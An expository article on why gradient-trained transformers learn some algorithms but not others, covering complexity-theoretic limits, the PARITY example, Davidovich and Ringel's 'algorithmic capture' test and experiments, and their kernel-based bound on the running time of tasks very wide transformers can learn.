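# Why transformers learn some algorithms and not others: the inductive bias against high-complexity procedures

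## What transformers can represent and what training finds

A transformer is a neural network that takes in a sequence of tokens (words, pieces of words, digits, the nodes of a graph) and predicts an output, usually the next token. Nearly all large language models are transformers. Theorists study transformers as models of computation, much as they study circuits or Turing machines, and have found that a transformer can in principle compute almost anything if it is large enough or may write out intermediate steps. But gradient training, which adjusts the network's weights little by little to reduce its errors on examples, finds some procedures quickly and hardly ever finds others, even some that fit in one line of code.

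Expressivity refers to the functions a network can compute with some setting of its weights, and learnability to the functions training can reach with a feasible amount of data and computation. A model cannot learn what it cannot represent, as Bhattamishra (2026) points out in *Expressivity and Learnability of Sequence Models*, but standard training may not find a small network that does a task, even if one exists. Many functions usually fit the same training data, and the tendency of an architecture and its training method to produce some of these functions rather than others is called inductive bias. Davidovich and Ringel (2026) argue in *Algorithmic Task Capture, Computational Complexity, and Inductive Bias of Infinite Transformers* that in very wide transformers this bias is against procedures of high computational complexity, though other researchers attribute the failures of training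 to different causes.

### A forward pass and its cost

The network first turns each of the T input tokens into a vector and adds a positional encoding, a vector that marks the token's place in the sequence. The results pass through a stack of layers. Each layer begins with attention, which moves information between tokens. The layer computes three vectors for every token: a query, a key and a value. The score between token i and token j is the inner product of i's query with j's key, divided by a constant. Softmax turns token i's scores into positive weights that sum to one, and token i receives the weighted average of all the values. Each layer runs several of these computations, called attention heads, in parallel. A small feed-forward network then transforms each token's vector separately. One trip through the whole stack is a forward pass. The network's depth is the number of layers,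 and its width is roughly the length of the vectors and the number of heads.

Davidovich and Ringel count the operations. Every query meets every key, which makes T² pairs, and with vectors of length d each pair costs about 2d operations. The softmax adds something of order T², and averaging the values adds about 2dT² more. The rest of the layer handles tokens one at a time, so its cost grows only in proportion to T. For long inputs, a network with L layers and H heads therefore needs on the order of L·H·d·T² operations. If depth and width stay fixed, L, H and d are constants and only the T² is left: double the input and the pass costs about four times as much. (Many language models let a token attend only to earlier tokens. That halves the number of pairs and leaves the square.)

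This count limits what a transformer can express. An ordinary computer can run one pass of a fixed-size transformer in about T² steps, so a single pass cannot compute anything that requires substantially more steps than that.

### Three results that seem to disagree

A forward pass performs many computations, but in few sequential steps. Merrill and Sabharwal (2022) formalized this limit in *The Parallelism Tradeoff*. They proved that a transformer of fixed depth, whose numbers have a precision of order log T bits for an input of length T, can solve only problems in a class called TC0. This class contains the problems that can be solved by constant-depth, polynomial-size circuits of threshold gates, which output 1 if, say, at least k of their inputs are 1. Constant depth means that the longest chain of gates from input to output stays the same length as the input grows. Polynomial size means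 that the number of gates may grow as any fixed power of T.

Such a transformer cannot solve systems of linear equations exactly, or decide whether an arbitrary context-free grammar generates a given string, unless TC0 equals P, the class of problems solvable in polynomial time. The usual conjecture is that the two classes differ, but the question is still open, according to the survey *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026). The theorem applies only to sufficiently long inputs, so a transformer could still solve short instances of these problems.

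Transformers can solve more problems when they use chain of thought, the intermediate tokens a model writes before its answer. The model appends each token to its input and runs again, so the growing text serves as a memory. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, showed that r such steps are enough to simulate r steps of a Turing machine, an abstract computer whose head reads and writes one cell of a tape at a time. Each new token records what the machine has just done. To work out the next step, the transformer adds up the recorded head movements to locate the head, uses attention to find the last time the head was at that cell, and reads off the symbol it wrote there. With polynomially many steps, transformers solve exactly the problems in P. With no limit on the number of steps, they are Turing-complete, meaning they can carry out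 any computation. Many of the proofs assumed an idealised form of attention, but Kolaitis and Sengupta list a 2026 proof that covers the softmax attention of real models.

Even small increases in the number of chain-of-thought steps let transformers solve new problems. *A Tight Hierarchy for Chain of Thought* (Le, Pavan and Vinodchandran, 2026) proves that for any step limit r at least as large as the input length, and any ε > 0, transformers can solve some problem in r^(1+ε) steps that they cannot solve in r steps. So transformers can solve some problems in about r^1.01 steps that they cannot solve in any fixed multiple of r steps.

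The other way to escape these limits is to make the transformer wider. As the number of heads and the length of the vectors go to infinity, a transformer becomes a universal approximator, meaning that some setting of its weights comes arbitrarily close to effectively any function. This is possible because a big enough feed-forward network can act as a lookup table with a unit for every possible input. *Parity, Sensitivity, and Transformers* (Kozachinskiy, Steifer and Wałęga, 2026) recalls that a sufficiently large network can compute any function from bit strings to a yes or no, but that a naive construction grows exponentially with the length of the string. More modest growth helps much less. Kolaitis and Sengupta report that when the vectors' length may grow as a power of T and precision stays logarithmic, transformers capture all of TC0, but the upper bound on what they can compute does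 not change.

The three results are compatible because they let different resources grow.

| What grows with the input | What stays fixed | What some setting of the weights can compute |
|---|---|---|
| Only the precision, as log T | Depth and width; no intermediate tokens | Problems in TC0 at most |
| The number of intermediate tokens | Depth and width | P with polynomially many tokens; any computation with no limit |
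| Width, without limit | Depth; a single pass | Effectively any function |

All of these results also concern whether suitable weights exist. In *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)*, Kraus, Sarrof and colleagues (2026) point out that the theorems about chain of thought establish that a simulation of a Turing machine exists, but leave open whether a model can learn one from a finite set of examples.

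### PARITY: weights that exist and training that misses them

The standard example of the gap is PARITY, the task of deciding whether a bit string contains an even number of ones. The answer is yes for 1001, which has two ones, and no for 10110, which has three.

*Theoretical Limitations of Self-Attention in Neural Sequence Models* (Hahn, 2019) proved that transformers with hard attention, in which a head picks out a single token instead of averaging over many, cannot represent PARITY. *Overcoming a Theoretical Limitation of Self-Attention* (Chiang and Cholak, 2022) then gave the weights of a two-layer softmax transformer that computes PARITY for inputs of every length.

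Their construction is worth following, because it is so unlike what a person would do. Put a marker token at position 0 and number the bits from 1, which makes N = T + 1 positions, and let k be the number of ones. In layer one, a single head gives all positions equal weight. Attention can only average, so the result is k/N rather than k. Each position i also carries the number i/N in its positional encoding. From these the feed-forward network computes

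[max(0, k − i − 1) − 2·max(0, k − i) + max(0, k − i + 1)] / N

which equals 1/N at the position where i = k and zero everywhere else. The row of positions has become a ruler with a mark at k. Layer two only has to tell whether the mark sits at an odd or an even position. One of its heads gives more weight to odd positions, the other to even ones, and the network takes the difference. The sign of that difference is the answer. For 10110 the count is 3, the mark falls on position 3, and the network reports an odd number of ones.

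Chiang and Cholak ran this network on strings of up to 1,000 bits and it made no mistakes, but its confidence was always low. The margin that determines the answer shrinks as 1/N², where N is the string length, so at about 1,000 bits the output probability is within a millionth of one half. Layer normalisation, a rescaling step that most transformers include, can amplify this margin.

The positional encoding i/N depends on the length of the whole input, which real models do not usually provide. Kozachinskiy and colleagues have since removed this assumption and several other impractical ones, but their construction uses four layers instead of two. They also proved that one layer is never enough. Little doubt remains that a small, realistic transformer can represent PARITY.

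Chiang and Cholak could not train transformers to learn PARITY from random weights, even with the same number of layers and heads and the same positional encodings as their hand-built network. They tried many other settings "to no avail". More recently, *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test* (Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson, 2026) found that transformers fail on PARITY even on the examples in their own training data. These networks therefore do not reach any function that fits the data, even by memorising it.

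Recurrent networks don't have this difficulty. This older design reads tokens one by one and updates a fixed-size internal state, and PARITY needs only one bit of state, which flips whenever a 1 arrives. *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?* (Hahn and Rofin, 2024) cites experiments in which recurrent models fit PARITY easily and stay correct on strings longer than those in training. Chiang and Cholak credit Rumelhart and colleagues (1986) with showing that even a plain feed-forward network can learn the task from random weights for strings of one fixed length. So PARITY is hard for gradient training of transformers, but it doesn't seem to be hard for gradient training in general. The leading explanation has to do with how strongly the answer depends on every bit.

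### Five meanings of "complexity"

The claim that PARITY is too complex for transformers to learn could mean at least five things, which are not consistent with one another.

An algorithm's running time is the number of elementary steps it needs, as a function of T. Recognising the strings of a context-free language is fairly slow. The best algorithm that Merrill and Sabharwal cite takes about as long as multiplying two T-by-T matrices, which is more than T² steps.

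Depth is the number of steps that must happen one after another, however many processors share the work. Finding the final order of five objects after T given reshufflings takes only time proportional to T. Yet Kraus and colleagues note that complexity theorists believe this problem lies outside TC0, which would mean that no circuit of constant depth and polynomial size can solve it. A forward pass can do on the order of T² operations, which is more than enough for the total work, but it has too few successive stages.

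Description length, also known as Kolmogorov complexity, is the size of the shortest program for the task. A program that checks whether a logical formula can be true by trying every assignment of true and false to its variables is a few lines long but takes exponential time to run. Davidovich and Ringel also stress that an algorithm's running time grows with the input, while the length of its description stays fixed.

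The number of samples is how many examples a learner needs to get the function right. Davidovich and Ringel's example is k-sparse parity, the parity of k particular bits out of T, where the learner does not know which k. Anyone who knows the positions can compute the answer in about k steps, but finding them may take many examples, and how many depends on the learner. Hahn and Rofin cite evidence that transformers learn sparse parities well when k is a small constant. Bhattamishra distinguishes statistical hardness, where learning is blocked by a shortage of samples, from computational hardness, where the data are sufficient to identify a good solution but the search for it is intractable.

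Sensitivity measures how much the output depends on individual parts of the input. For a yes-or-no function of T bits, the usual measure is average sensitivity, which is the number of single-bit flips that would change the output, averaged over all inputs. A function that returns the first bit has average sensitivity 1. The majority function, which outputs 1 when more than half the bits are ones, has average sensitivity of order √T, because a single flip changes the output only when the numbers of ones and zeros are nearly equal.

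PARITY scores low on almost all of these measures. Its running time is linear, since one pass over the string with one bit of memory is enough. Its depth is constant, since T threshold gates can test whether the string has at least one 1, at least two, and so on up to T, and a final gate can add the odd-numbered results and subtract the even-numbered ones. Its program is about as short as possible. It can also be learned from few samples if the learner already knows that the answer is the parity of some subset of the bits. Each example is then a linear equation modulo 2, and slightly more than T random examples are usually enough to solve for the subset. PARITY scores high only on sensitivity. Flipping any bit changes the answer on every input, so its average sensitivity is T, the highest value possible.

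PARITY is therefore hard to reconcile with an explanation of training's limits based on running time alone. But it doesn't show that sensitivity explains everything, because many hard tasks score high on several measures at once. The reshuffling problem, for example, probably needs growing depth, but it is also highly sensitive, because replacing any single reshuffling with a different one always changes the final order. A transformer that fails to learn it could be failing for either reason or both, so the failure wouldn't show which property training disfavours, or why.

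## A test for whether a network has learned an algorithm

To explain why transformers fail to learn some algorithms, we need a way to tell when they have learned one. Accuracy on inputs like those in the training data is weak evidence. A network that correctly sorts lists of 20 numbers may have a procedure that would sort any list, or it may rely on regularities that hold only for lists of about that length. Testing on longer lists distinguishes the two cases, so researchers usually test for length generalization, correct performance on inputs longer than any in the training data. Davidovich and Ringel propose a more lenient test, algorithmic capture, which lets the network train on some longer inputs as long as the number of extra examples grows very slowly with input length.

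### The definition

Davidovich and Ringel define capture for combinatorial tasks. Each instance of such a task has a set of candidate answers, each with a score, and the right answer is the candidate with the lowest score. For sorting, the candidates are all the rearrangements of the list, and the score is the sum of the drops between neighbouring elements. The arrangement 3, 1, 2 scores 2 because of the drop from 3 to 1, while 1, 2, 3 scores 0. Some tasks, such as finding the length of the shortest path through a graph, require only the lowest score, not the candidate itself. Almost any problem fits this format.

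A task also needs a rule for generating random instances of every size T. The network only has to be right on most of these instances, so capture is a claim about typical inputs. A network could capture a task and still fail, at every size, on some rare kind of instance. (The algorithms in Davidovich and Ringel's running-time bound, which they call efficient polynomial-time heuristic schemes, have the same tolerance for rare errors.)

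The test then has four steps:

1. Choose an acceptable error rate δ, such as 5%.
2. Train the network on P₀ random instances of size at most T₀, until its error rate on new instances is no higher than δ.
3. Pick any larger size T and continue training on at most C₀·log(T/T₀) further instances.
4. Measure the error rate on random instances of size T. It must again be no higher than δ.

The network has captured the task if it passes at every T above T₀ with the same C₀. The three constants can be arbitrarily large, and they can be larger for a stricter δ, but none may depend on T. The definition requires only that some suitable T₀ exists, so a network that fails when it starts from size 10 might still pass when it starts from size 50.

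The test allows few further examples as T grows. Suppose a hypothetical network starts at T₀ = 50, needs P₀ = 100,000 examples to reach 5% error there, and has C₀ = 2,000. Increasing T to 10,000 multiplies it by 200, and the natural logarithm of 200 is about 5.3, so the network may use about 2,000 × 5.3 = 10,600 further examples, roughly a tenth of P₀. Increasing T again to 1,000,000 allows only about 9,200 more. If the total allowed grew in proportion to T instead, the network could use 20 million further examples by T = 10,000.

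### Why the budget is logarithmic

With a budget of zero, a network could fail for a reason that has little to do with whether it found the right procedure. *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)* (Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues, 2024) proves that softmax attention cannot stay focused on one token as the input grows. Let s be the difference between the highest and lowest scores an attention head assigns. Softmax exponentiates the scores, so the top token can outweigh any other by a factor of at most e^s, and no token among n can receive more than e^s/n of the attention. In a transformer with a finite vocabulary, s stays below a fixed limit however long the input is, so every token's share shrinks towards zero in proportion to 1/n.

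They also trained a small network with one attention head to find the largest item in a set of up to 16. On sets of that size, the head put nearly all its weight on the right item. As they repeatedly doubled the number of items, the weights became nearly uniform. Attention heads in Gemma 2B, a Google language model, similarly spread their weight more evenly as lists got longer.

The effect is large at realistic values of s. When Veličković and colleagues gave Gemma 2B a code file of about 4,000 tokens, s averaged 5.69 across the attention heads, and e^5.69 is about 296. At best, a head with this value of s gives the relevant token the top score and all the others the bottom one. The relevant token then receives 296/(296 + 49), or 86%, of the attention among 50 tokens, but only 3% among 10,000. At that length, the head's output to later layers is mostly an average of the other tokens. In *Long-Context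 Generalization with Sparse Attention*, a 2025 paper on alternatives to softmax, the accuracy of an ordinary softmax model fell from 100% to below 1% as the test sequences lengthened.

More training can repair this without teaching the network anything new about the task. To restore the 86% share at 10,000 tokens, s has to increase by about 5.3, the logarithm of 200. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) derives that, in general, the gap between the relevant score and the rest must grow like the logarithm of the input's length. Because layer normalisation holds the token vectors to a roughly constant length, a wider gap requires larger query and key weights, which change only through training. The required widening has the same form as Davidovich and Ringel's budget, log(T/T₀), which makes the budget look natural, but a fixed number of examples is not guaranteed to widen the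 gap by a fixed amount.

Some computations still work when attention spreads out. *Exposing Attention Glitches with Flip-Flop Language Modeling* (2023) points out that a layer can filter out what irrelevant tokens contribute, so that they only make its output smaller, and layer normalisation can then restore the size. Chiang and Cholak's hand-built PARITY network relies on an even spread of attention to count the ones. Changing the softmax also helps. *Scalable-Softmax Is Superior for Attention* (2025) describes a version that adjusts for input length, and models that used it kept their losses much lower than standard transformers on texts well beyond the training length. So a network may need some of the extra examples because of how softmax works, rather than because the task is difficult.

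Davidovich and Ringel cite *Inductive Biases and Variable Creation in Self-Attention Mechanisms* (Edelman, Goel and colleagues, 2021) for the logarithmic form. Edelman and colleagues studied sparse functions, whose values depend on only a few of the T tokens. They proved that, for transformers with bounded weights, the number of examples needed to learn such a function grows only with log T. Their proof measures how many effectively different functions the network can compute. Attention weights sum to one, so if every score shifts slightly, the effect on the output depends on the largest shift at any one token, not the total across tokens. Longer inputs therefore add little to the variety of functions, and a few extra examples are enough to choose among them.

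This result only partly supports the budget. Sorting and minimum cut are not sparse, because their answers depend on the whole input. The theorem also covers only networks trained and run on inputs of a single length. It shows how many examples are needed for performance on the training data to reliably predict performance on new data. It does not show that gradient training will find a suitable network, or that a network trained on 50-token inputs can adapt to 10,000 tokens with little further training.

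A budget that grew as a power of T would be too large, because the network could learn each new size almost from scratch. In a yes-or-no task, each example's label carries at most one bit of information about the task, so a logarithmic number of labels carries at most a logarithmic number of bits. That is enough to convey a few numbers about as large as T, such as a new setting for how sharply to focus attention, but far too little to convey a separate fact about each of the T positions, which a budget proportional to T would allow.

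### The tasks that networks captured

Davidovich and Ringel tried six tasks on small transformers, each experiment taking about 24 hours on a consumer graphics card.

| Task | Answer the network must give | Layers | Starting size T₀ | Captured? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Induction | One token | 2 | 50 | Yes |
| Sorting | The whole sorted list, one number at a time | 2 | 50 | Yes |
| String matching | Yes or no | 3 | 50 | On average |
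| Grammar recognition | Yes or no | 12 | 10 | No |
| Shortest path | A number | 4; a deeper version has 4 or 40 | 10 | No |
| Minimum cut | A number | 4 and 40 | 10 | No |

For the first four tasks, they typically raised the maximum length by 20% at a time, which takes about 29 steps to get from 50 to 10,000. At each step they trained the network on lengths drawn evenly between the old and new maximums until the error was back within the threshold, and they kept a running total of the examples. Because each step multiplies T by the same factor, a logarithmic budget allows the same number of examples for each, about 365 with the invented C₀ of 2,000. So in practice the test is whether going from 5,000 to 6,000 takes many more examples than going from 50 to 60.

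Induction means continuing a pattern that appeared earlier in the text. Davidovich and Ringel filled a sequence with random tokens from a vocabulary of 1,024, then placed a trigger token once in the first half and again at the very end. The network had to output the token that followed the first trigger. Two layers are enough. In the first, every position copies the identity of the token before it. In the second, the final position attends to the position that copied the trigger, and outputs the token there. The network captured the task from size 50 to 10,000, averaged over five training runs with different random starting weights.

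No finite experiment can show that a budget holds at every size, and over a 200-fold range a logarithm is hard to distinguish from a slowly growing power. Suppose the number of extra examples were actually proportional to (T/T₀)^0.1 − 1. A logarithmic curve that agreed with this one at 10,000 would differ from it between 50 and 10,000 by at most 7% of the final total. Variation among five runs could easily hide a difference of that size. But the power curve eventually overtakes any logarithm, so a network that followed it would not have captured the task. Davidovich and Ringel therefore describe their results as evidence of capture.

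The induction network's positional encoding was also tuned for this range. The network used rotary positional encoding, which rotates each query and key by an angle that grows with the token's position. Davidovich and Ringel raised the constant that controls the speed of these rotations from the usual 10,000 to 500,000 to keep the network stable up to 10,000 tokens. The same setting might not work for much longer inputs, but the definition requires the network to succeed on all of them.

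In the sorting task, the network received a list of T numbers followed by a separator and had to write out the list in order. The numbers came from vocabularies of 100, 200 or 300 values and could repeat. The two-layer network captured the task, meeting a threshold of 5% error per token averaged over three runs for each vocabulary.

That threshold becomes easier to meet as lists get longer. A list of 50 numbers drawn from 100 possible values contains about 40 different values, so a network that repeated the last number in the sorted list so far would be wrong about 80% of the time. A list of 2,000 numbers still contains at most 100 different values, so the same rule would be wrong at most 5% of the time and would meet the threshold. (This assumes that the network is given the correct earlier numbers when it predicts the next one, as it is in training.) The hard part of the task, predicting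 when one value runs out and which comes next, makes up a shrinking share of the score. Another version of Davidovich and Ringel's paper avoids the problem by using distinct integers from 0 to 999, so that repeating the last number is always wrong. It also reports capture, with a four-layer network, but without repeats these lists cannot be longer than 1,000 numbers.

Measuring training data by the number of examples also favours sorting over induction. A sorting example gives the network a correct answer for each of its T positions, while an induction example gives it just one. At large sizes, a logarithmic number of sorting examples therefore provides far more feedback than the same number of induction examples, so the bit-counting argument against relearning no longer applies.

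For string matching, the network had to decide whether a three-letter pattern appeared anywhere in a random string over a 26-letter alphabet. Davidovich and Ringel planted near misses, which match the pattern in two of the three places, in the strings that didn't contain it. Near misses also occur by chance, about four times per 1,000 letters, so longer strings contain more of them. Davidovich and Ringel tested error thresholds of 10%, 5% and 2% on a network with three layers and a single attention head.

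The average over five runs was consistent with capture, but individual runs changed slope. On a graph of extra examples against log T, a captured task should stay under a straight line whose slope is C₀. A run that keeps getting steeper would eventually cross any such line. Averaging can hide this, because a run that gets steeper and one that flattens out may average to a curve that looks straight. The evidence for capture is therefore weaker for string matching than for induction.

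### The tasks that networks did not capture

The hardest yes-or-no task was recognising strings generated by a context-free grammar. Such a grammar is a set of rules for expanding symbols into other symbols, much as a sentence expands into a subject and a predicate. Davidovich and Ringel's grammar had 20 variables (symbols that still need expanding) and 16 terminals (the symbols in finished strings). Each rule turned a variable into two variables or one terminal.

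Half of the test strings followed the grammar. To create the other half, Davidovich and Ringel took a valid string and the tree of expansions that produced it, and replaced one branch with another of the same length. The new branch came from a variable that no rule permits in that place. Each piece of the resulting string looks correct by itself, but the pieces don't fit together, so a network cannot reliably detect the error from the frequencies of symbols or short phrases.

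The 12-layer network did not capture this task. Davidovich and Ringel ran it four times, with error thresholds of 40%, 20% and 10%, where random guessing gives 50%. The failure fits their view that training disfavours procedures that take many steps, since the best general algorithm for the problem takes more than T² steps. However, some strings may be mislabelled, because the replacement procedure does not rule out that a string with a forbidden branch could still follow the grammar through a different tree. How often this happens depends on how many different strings the grammar allows.

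The two remaining tasks use random geometric graphs. To make one, Davidovich and Ringel scattered T points at random in a box and connected any two that were closer than a set distance. One point served as the source and another as the target. In the shortest-path task, the network had to output only the number of edges on the shortest route between them. In the minimum-cut task, it had to output only the smallest number of edges that could be removed to leave no route from the source to the target. Neither task passed the test, even in the versions intended to use deeper networks.

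These failures are harder to interpret than the successes because Davidovich and Ringel trained the graph networks on the whole range of sizes at once, instead of raising the size by 20% at a time. Raising the size gradually might itself make a task easier to learn, since at each step the network only has to extend something that already almost works. The different training schedule may therefore partly explain the graph networks' failures.

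The starting size of 10 is another concern. In a graph with ten nodes, the shortest path has at most nine edges and usually far fewer, so rough local cues can help a lot. The minimum cut cannot exceed the number of edges at the source or at the target, so counting neighbours gives a reasonable guess. A network might reach the accuracy threshold at size 10 with shortcuts like these and then have to learn the real procedure at larger sizes, which would count against its budget. Since the definition allows any T₀, a fair claim of non-capture would also need failures from larger starting sizes.

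The deeper network's depth is uncertain in the shortest-path experiment. The caption of the results figure lists 40 layers, but the paper's appendix lists 4, the same as for the shallow network. If the appendix is right, the two networks had the same depth and width, so the experiment does not test whether more layers would help. The minimum-cut experiment does not have this discrepancy, and its deeper network still failed with 40 layers.

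The paper also gives two incompatible densities for its graphs. One passage puts the density near the point where a single large connected cluster first appears, while another bases its running times on the higher density where the whole graph becomes connected. At the lower density, many pairs of points have no route between them, so a network would have to recognise those cases as well as measure paths. The mix of connected and unconnected pairs could affect both how hard the task is and which shortcuts work.

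The six experiments do not isolate the task as the cause of success or failure, because all three captured tasks started from size 50 and all three failures started from size 10. The form of the answer also differs. A network that sorts runs once for each number it writes and can read what it has already written, so it gets 1,000 forward passes for a list of 1,000 numbers. A network given a graph has to produce its number in a single pass. Yet on an ordinary computer, sorting T numbers by comparing them and finding a shortest path in these graphs at the higher density both take on the order of T log T steps.

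## A bound on the running time of what very wide transformers can learn

Davidovich and Ringel prove that if an infinitely wide transformer captures a task, then an ordinary algorithm can solve most random instances of that task in little more than T³ steps. With one further assumption, they lower the bound to little more than T². If a task has no algorithm that fast, a transformer cannot capture it at any width. They prove this by converting the trained network into an algorithm and counting its steps.

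### Algorithms that may fail on rare instances

Davidovich and Ringel measure a task by its fastest efficient polynomial-time heuristic scheme (EPTHS) rather than by worst-case running time, because a network can capture a task and still fail on some rare kind of instance. An EPTHS of complexity O(T^k) has a separate version for every error rate δ. Each version correctly solves more than a 1 − δ fraction of random instances, once T is large enough, and takes on the order of η(1/δ)·T^k steps. The factor η can be any function of the error rate, even an exponential one, but it cannot depend on T. Reducing the error rate from 5% to 1% might therefore make the algorithm a million times slower, but it could not increase the running time from order T² to order T³.

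Any algorithm that is fast on average yields such a scheme. Suppose an algorithm always finds the right answer eventually, and 5% errors are acceptable. We can run it for up to 20 times its average running time and guess if it hasn't finished. By Markov's inequality, the running time reaches 20 times its average on at most 5% of instances, so the algorithm finishes on at least 95%. For an acceptable error rate δ, the time limit is the average running time divided by δ, which leaves the power of T unchanged.

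The converse fails. An algorithm that takes T steps on most instances but 2^T steps on a fraction 1/T of them has an exponential average running time. But for any fixed δ, the slow instances make up less than δ of the total once T is large enough, so a scheme that stops without solving them has complexity O(T). Proving that a task has no fast EPTHS therefore requires showing that some fixed fraction of random instances stays hard as T grows, which is a much stronger claim than that hard instances exist.

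### The trained network as a weighted sum

An infinitely wide network performs infinitely many operations in one forward pass, so counting those operations gives no limit at all. But for certain kinds of training there is a formula for the trained network's output on a new input X:

f(X) = α₁·K(X, X₁) + α₂·K(X, X₂) + … + α_P·K(X, X_P)

Here X₁ to X_P are the training inputs, and K is a kernel, a function that measures how similar two inputs are. Solving a system of linear equations gives the weights α that make the formula approximately reproduce the training answers. Theorists call this formula a kernel predictor.

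Suppose there are two training inputs with answers 1 and −1. Each has similarity 1 to itself and 0.5 to the other. The weights that reproduce both answers are 2 and −2, since 2 × 1 − 2 × 0.5 = 1 and 2 × 0.5 − 2 × 1 = −1. A new input with similarity 0.9 to the first and 0.6 to the second then gets the output 2 × 0.9 − 2 × 0.6 = 0.6.

Each architecture has two kernels, and the type of training determines which one applies. The neural network Gaussian process (NNGP) kernel is the covariance between the network's outputs on two inputs when its weights are drawn at random, so it is large when random networks tend to give similar outputs on the two inputs. It describes networks trained with weight decay (a steady pull of the weights towards zero) and random noise added to each update. The neural tangent kernel (NTK) measures how much a tiny training step on one input changes the output on the other.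 It describes plain gradient descent with very small steps.

Both kernels belong to the lazy regime. With the usual scaling of the weights, a very wide network can fit its data while each weight moves only slightly, so its internal features barely change and the kernel stays the same. In the rich regime, which requires a different scaling, the features change substantially during training, and no kernel fixed in advance describes the result.

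*Infinite attention* (Hron, Bahri and colleagues, 2020) showed that attention complicates this analysis. Most proofs about wide networks rely on randomness averaging out as layers widen, but an attention head's scores form a T-by-T matrix whose size doesn't grow with the width of the vectors. Its entries remain random, and every coordinate of the head's output depends on the same random matrix. In a simulated layer with vectors of length 1,000, the outputs of a single head were clearly not Gaussian, whereas the combined outputs of 100 heads were close to Gaussian. The paper proved that the outputs become Gaussian as the number of heads grows. Dividing the scores by a larger constant also gives a Gaussian limit, but with independent random queries and keys, all scores then shrink to zero and attention becomes a plain average over tokens. Davidovich and Ringel use the version with infinitely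 many heads, which keeps attention selective.

### The cost of comparing two inputs

The kernel predictor replaces an infinite forward pass with P similarities, so its running time depends on P and on how long each similarity takes to compute.

To compute K(X, X′) for two inputs X and X′ of T tokens each, we start with a T × T table Σ. The entry in row a and column b is the average inner product of the vector for token a in X and the vector for token b in X′, divided by the vectors' length. We also need the corresponding tables for X with itself and for X′ with itself. Each layer turns these tables into new ones, and the final tables give K(X, X′).

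The feed-forward part of a layer updates each entry of the table separately, which takes on the order of T² steps. Attention takes longer because it mixes tokens. Each head has its own random scores, which are Gaussian in the limit. The score between tokens a and c of X and the score between tokens b and e of X′ have covariance Σ_ab × Σ_ce. Softmax turns each head's scores into matrices of attention weights, A for X and A′ for X′. The new table is the average of A·Σ·A′ᵀ over all heads, where ᵀ means that the rows and columns of A′ are swapped.

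Hron and colleagues obtained a closed formula for this average by leaving out the softmax. Davidovich and Ringel keep the softmax and estimate the average by Monte Carlo sampling, computing A·Σ·A′ᵀ for each of M random draws of the scores and averaging the results.

A single draw involves T² correlated scores for each input. The standard method for drawing n correlated Gaussian numbers factorises an n-by-n covariance matrix, which takes on the order of n³ steps, or T⁶ here. Because the covariances have a product form, one can instead factor the table for X with itself as L·Lᵀ, fill a T-by-T matrix U with independent random numbers, and compute L·U·Lᵀ. The entries of the result have exactly the right covariances, and the largest matrix involved is T by T, so this takes on the order of T³ steps. For 1,000 tokens, that is about a billion steps instead of 10¹⁸. The scores for X′ must be correlated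 with those for X, but Davidovich and Ringel show that drawing them also takes about T³ steps, as does multiplying out A·Σ·A′ᵀ.

With P training examples and M draws per similarity, computing the whole predictor therefore takes on the order of P·M·T³ steps. The NTK adds terms at each layer, but the total number of steps is of the same order.

### Why longer inputs don't need more draws

This count would be of little use if M had to grow quickly with T. Sampling makes each of the T² entries in a table slightly wrong, and one might expect these errors to accumulate as inputs get longer.

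Softmax prevents this. The attention weights for a token are positive and sum to one, so every entry of A·Σ·A′ᵀ is a weighted average of entries of Σ. An average cannot be larger than the largest number that goes into it. Layer normalisation keeps the entries of Σ below a fixed limit, so the spread between draws also has a fixed limit, whatever the value of T. The error of one similarity then shrinks in proportion to 1/√M, and the error of the whole predictor is on the order of √(P/M). (This assumes that the weights α stay bounded as the number of examples grows. If they grew like √P instead, M would need an extra factor of P.)

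Errors also pass from one layer to the next in two ways. An error in Σ directly enters the weighted average, which cannot enlarge it. The error also changes the distribution of the scores in the next layer. Davidovich and Ringel bound this second effect by summing how strongly each attention weight depends on each score. Because the weights sum to one, this total stays below a constant even though the number of terms grows with T.

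The constant is large. If the largest entry of Σ is 1, the bound allows each attention layer to multiply a small error by 21. Over 12 layers, that is a factor of about 7 × 10¹⁵, before counting the feed-forward layers, and M has to grow with the square of this factor. Real errors may be far smaller, but the theorem describes how running time grows with T, not actual running times in practice. It also assumes a fixed depth. If the number of layers grew with T, the factor would grow too, and the bound would fail.

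### Adding up the steps

The last step uses the fact that capture allows only a logarithmic number of further examples. In the kernel version, the second round of training corrects the errors left by the first by adding another weighted sum of similarities. The final predictor therefore has P = P₀ + C₀·log(T/T₀) terms.

The definition of capture leaves room for sampling error. When the answer is a whole number, as in the graph tasks, capture requires the network's output to be within 1/3 of the right answer on most instances. If sampling adds an error of less than 1/6, the estimate is still within 1/2, and rounding gives the right number. To keep the sampling error that small on all but a fraction δ/2 of instances, M has to be proportional to P·log(1/δ). The total number of steps is then on the order of P²·log(1/δ)·T³. Since P grows like log T, this grows like T³·(log T)² for a fixed δ.

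Any power of log T grows more slowly than T^ε for every ε > 0, so Davidovich and Ringel write the result as O(T^(3+ε)). A lazy, infinitely wide transformer that captures a task provides an EPTHS of this complexity. If the fastest EPTHS for a task takes T⁴ steps, no such transformer can capture the task.

This argument depends on the number of examples being small. Davidovich and Ringel calculate that if the network could use T^κ further examples, the exponent would rise to 3 + 2κ. With a number of examples proportional to T, the limit would be about T⁵.

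The count also leaves out training. Including it wouldn't change the exponent, because finding the weights α takes about P² further similarities, and P² is only a power of log T. But the algorithm still needs solved training examples, some of which may be as large as the instance it has to solve. The theorem therefore gives a fast algorithm that receives roughly log T solved examples as extra input. This doesn't matter when solved examples are easy to produce, as in the grammar task, where the procedure that generates a string also labels it. For other tasks, a proof that ordinary algorithms, which receive no solved examples, are slow might not rule out capture.

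### From T³ to T²

Computing a transformer's kernel takes longer than running a finite network, so Davidovich and Ringel consider replacing the infinite network with a finite one wide enough to imitate it. If the finite network has N heads and vectors of length N, a forward pass takes on the order of N²·T² steps. The remaining problem is to find how large N must be.

They assume that the outputs of the finite and infinite networks differ by an amount on the order of P^γ/N, where γ is a constant that depends on the architecture. To keep this difference small, N has to grow in proportion to P^γ, that is, like (log T)^γ. The forward pass then takes on the order of (log T)^(2γ)·T² steps, which gives a bound of O(T^(2+ε)).

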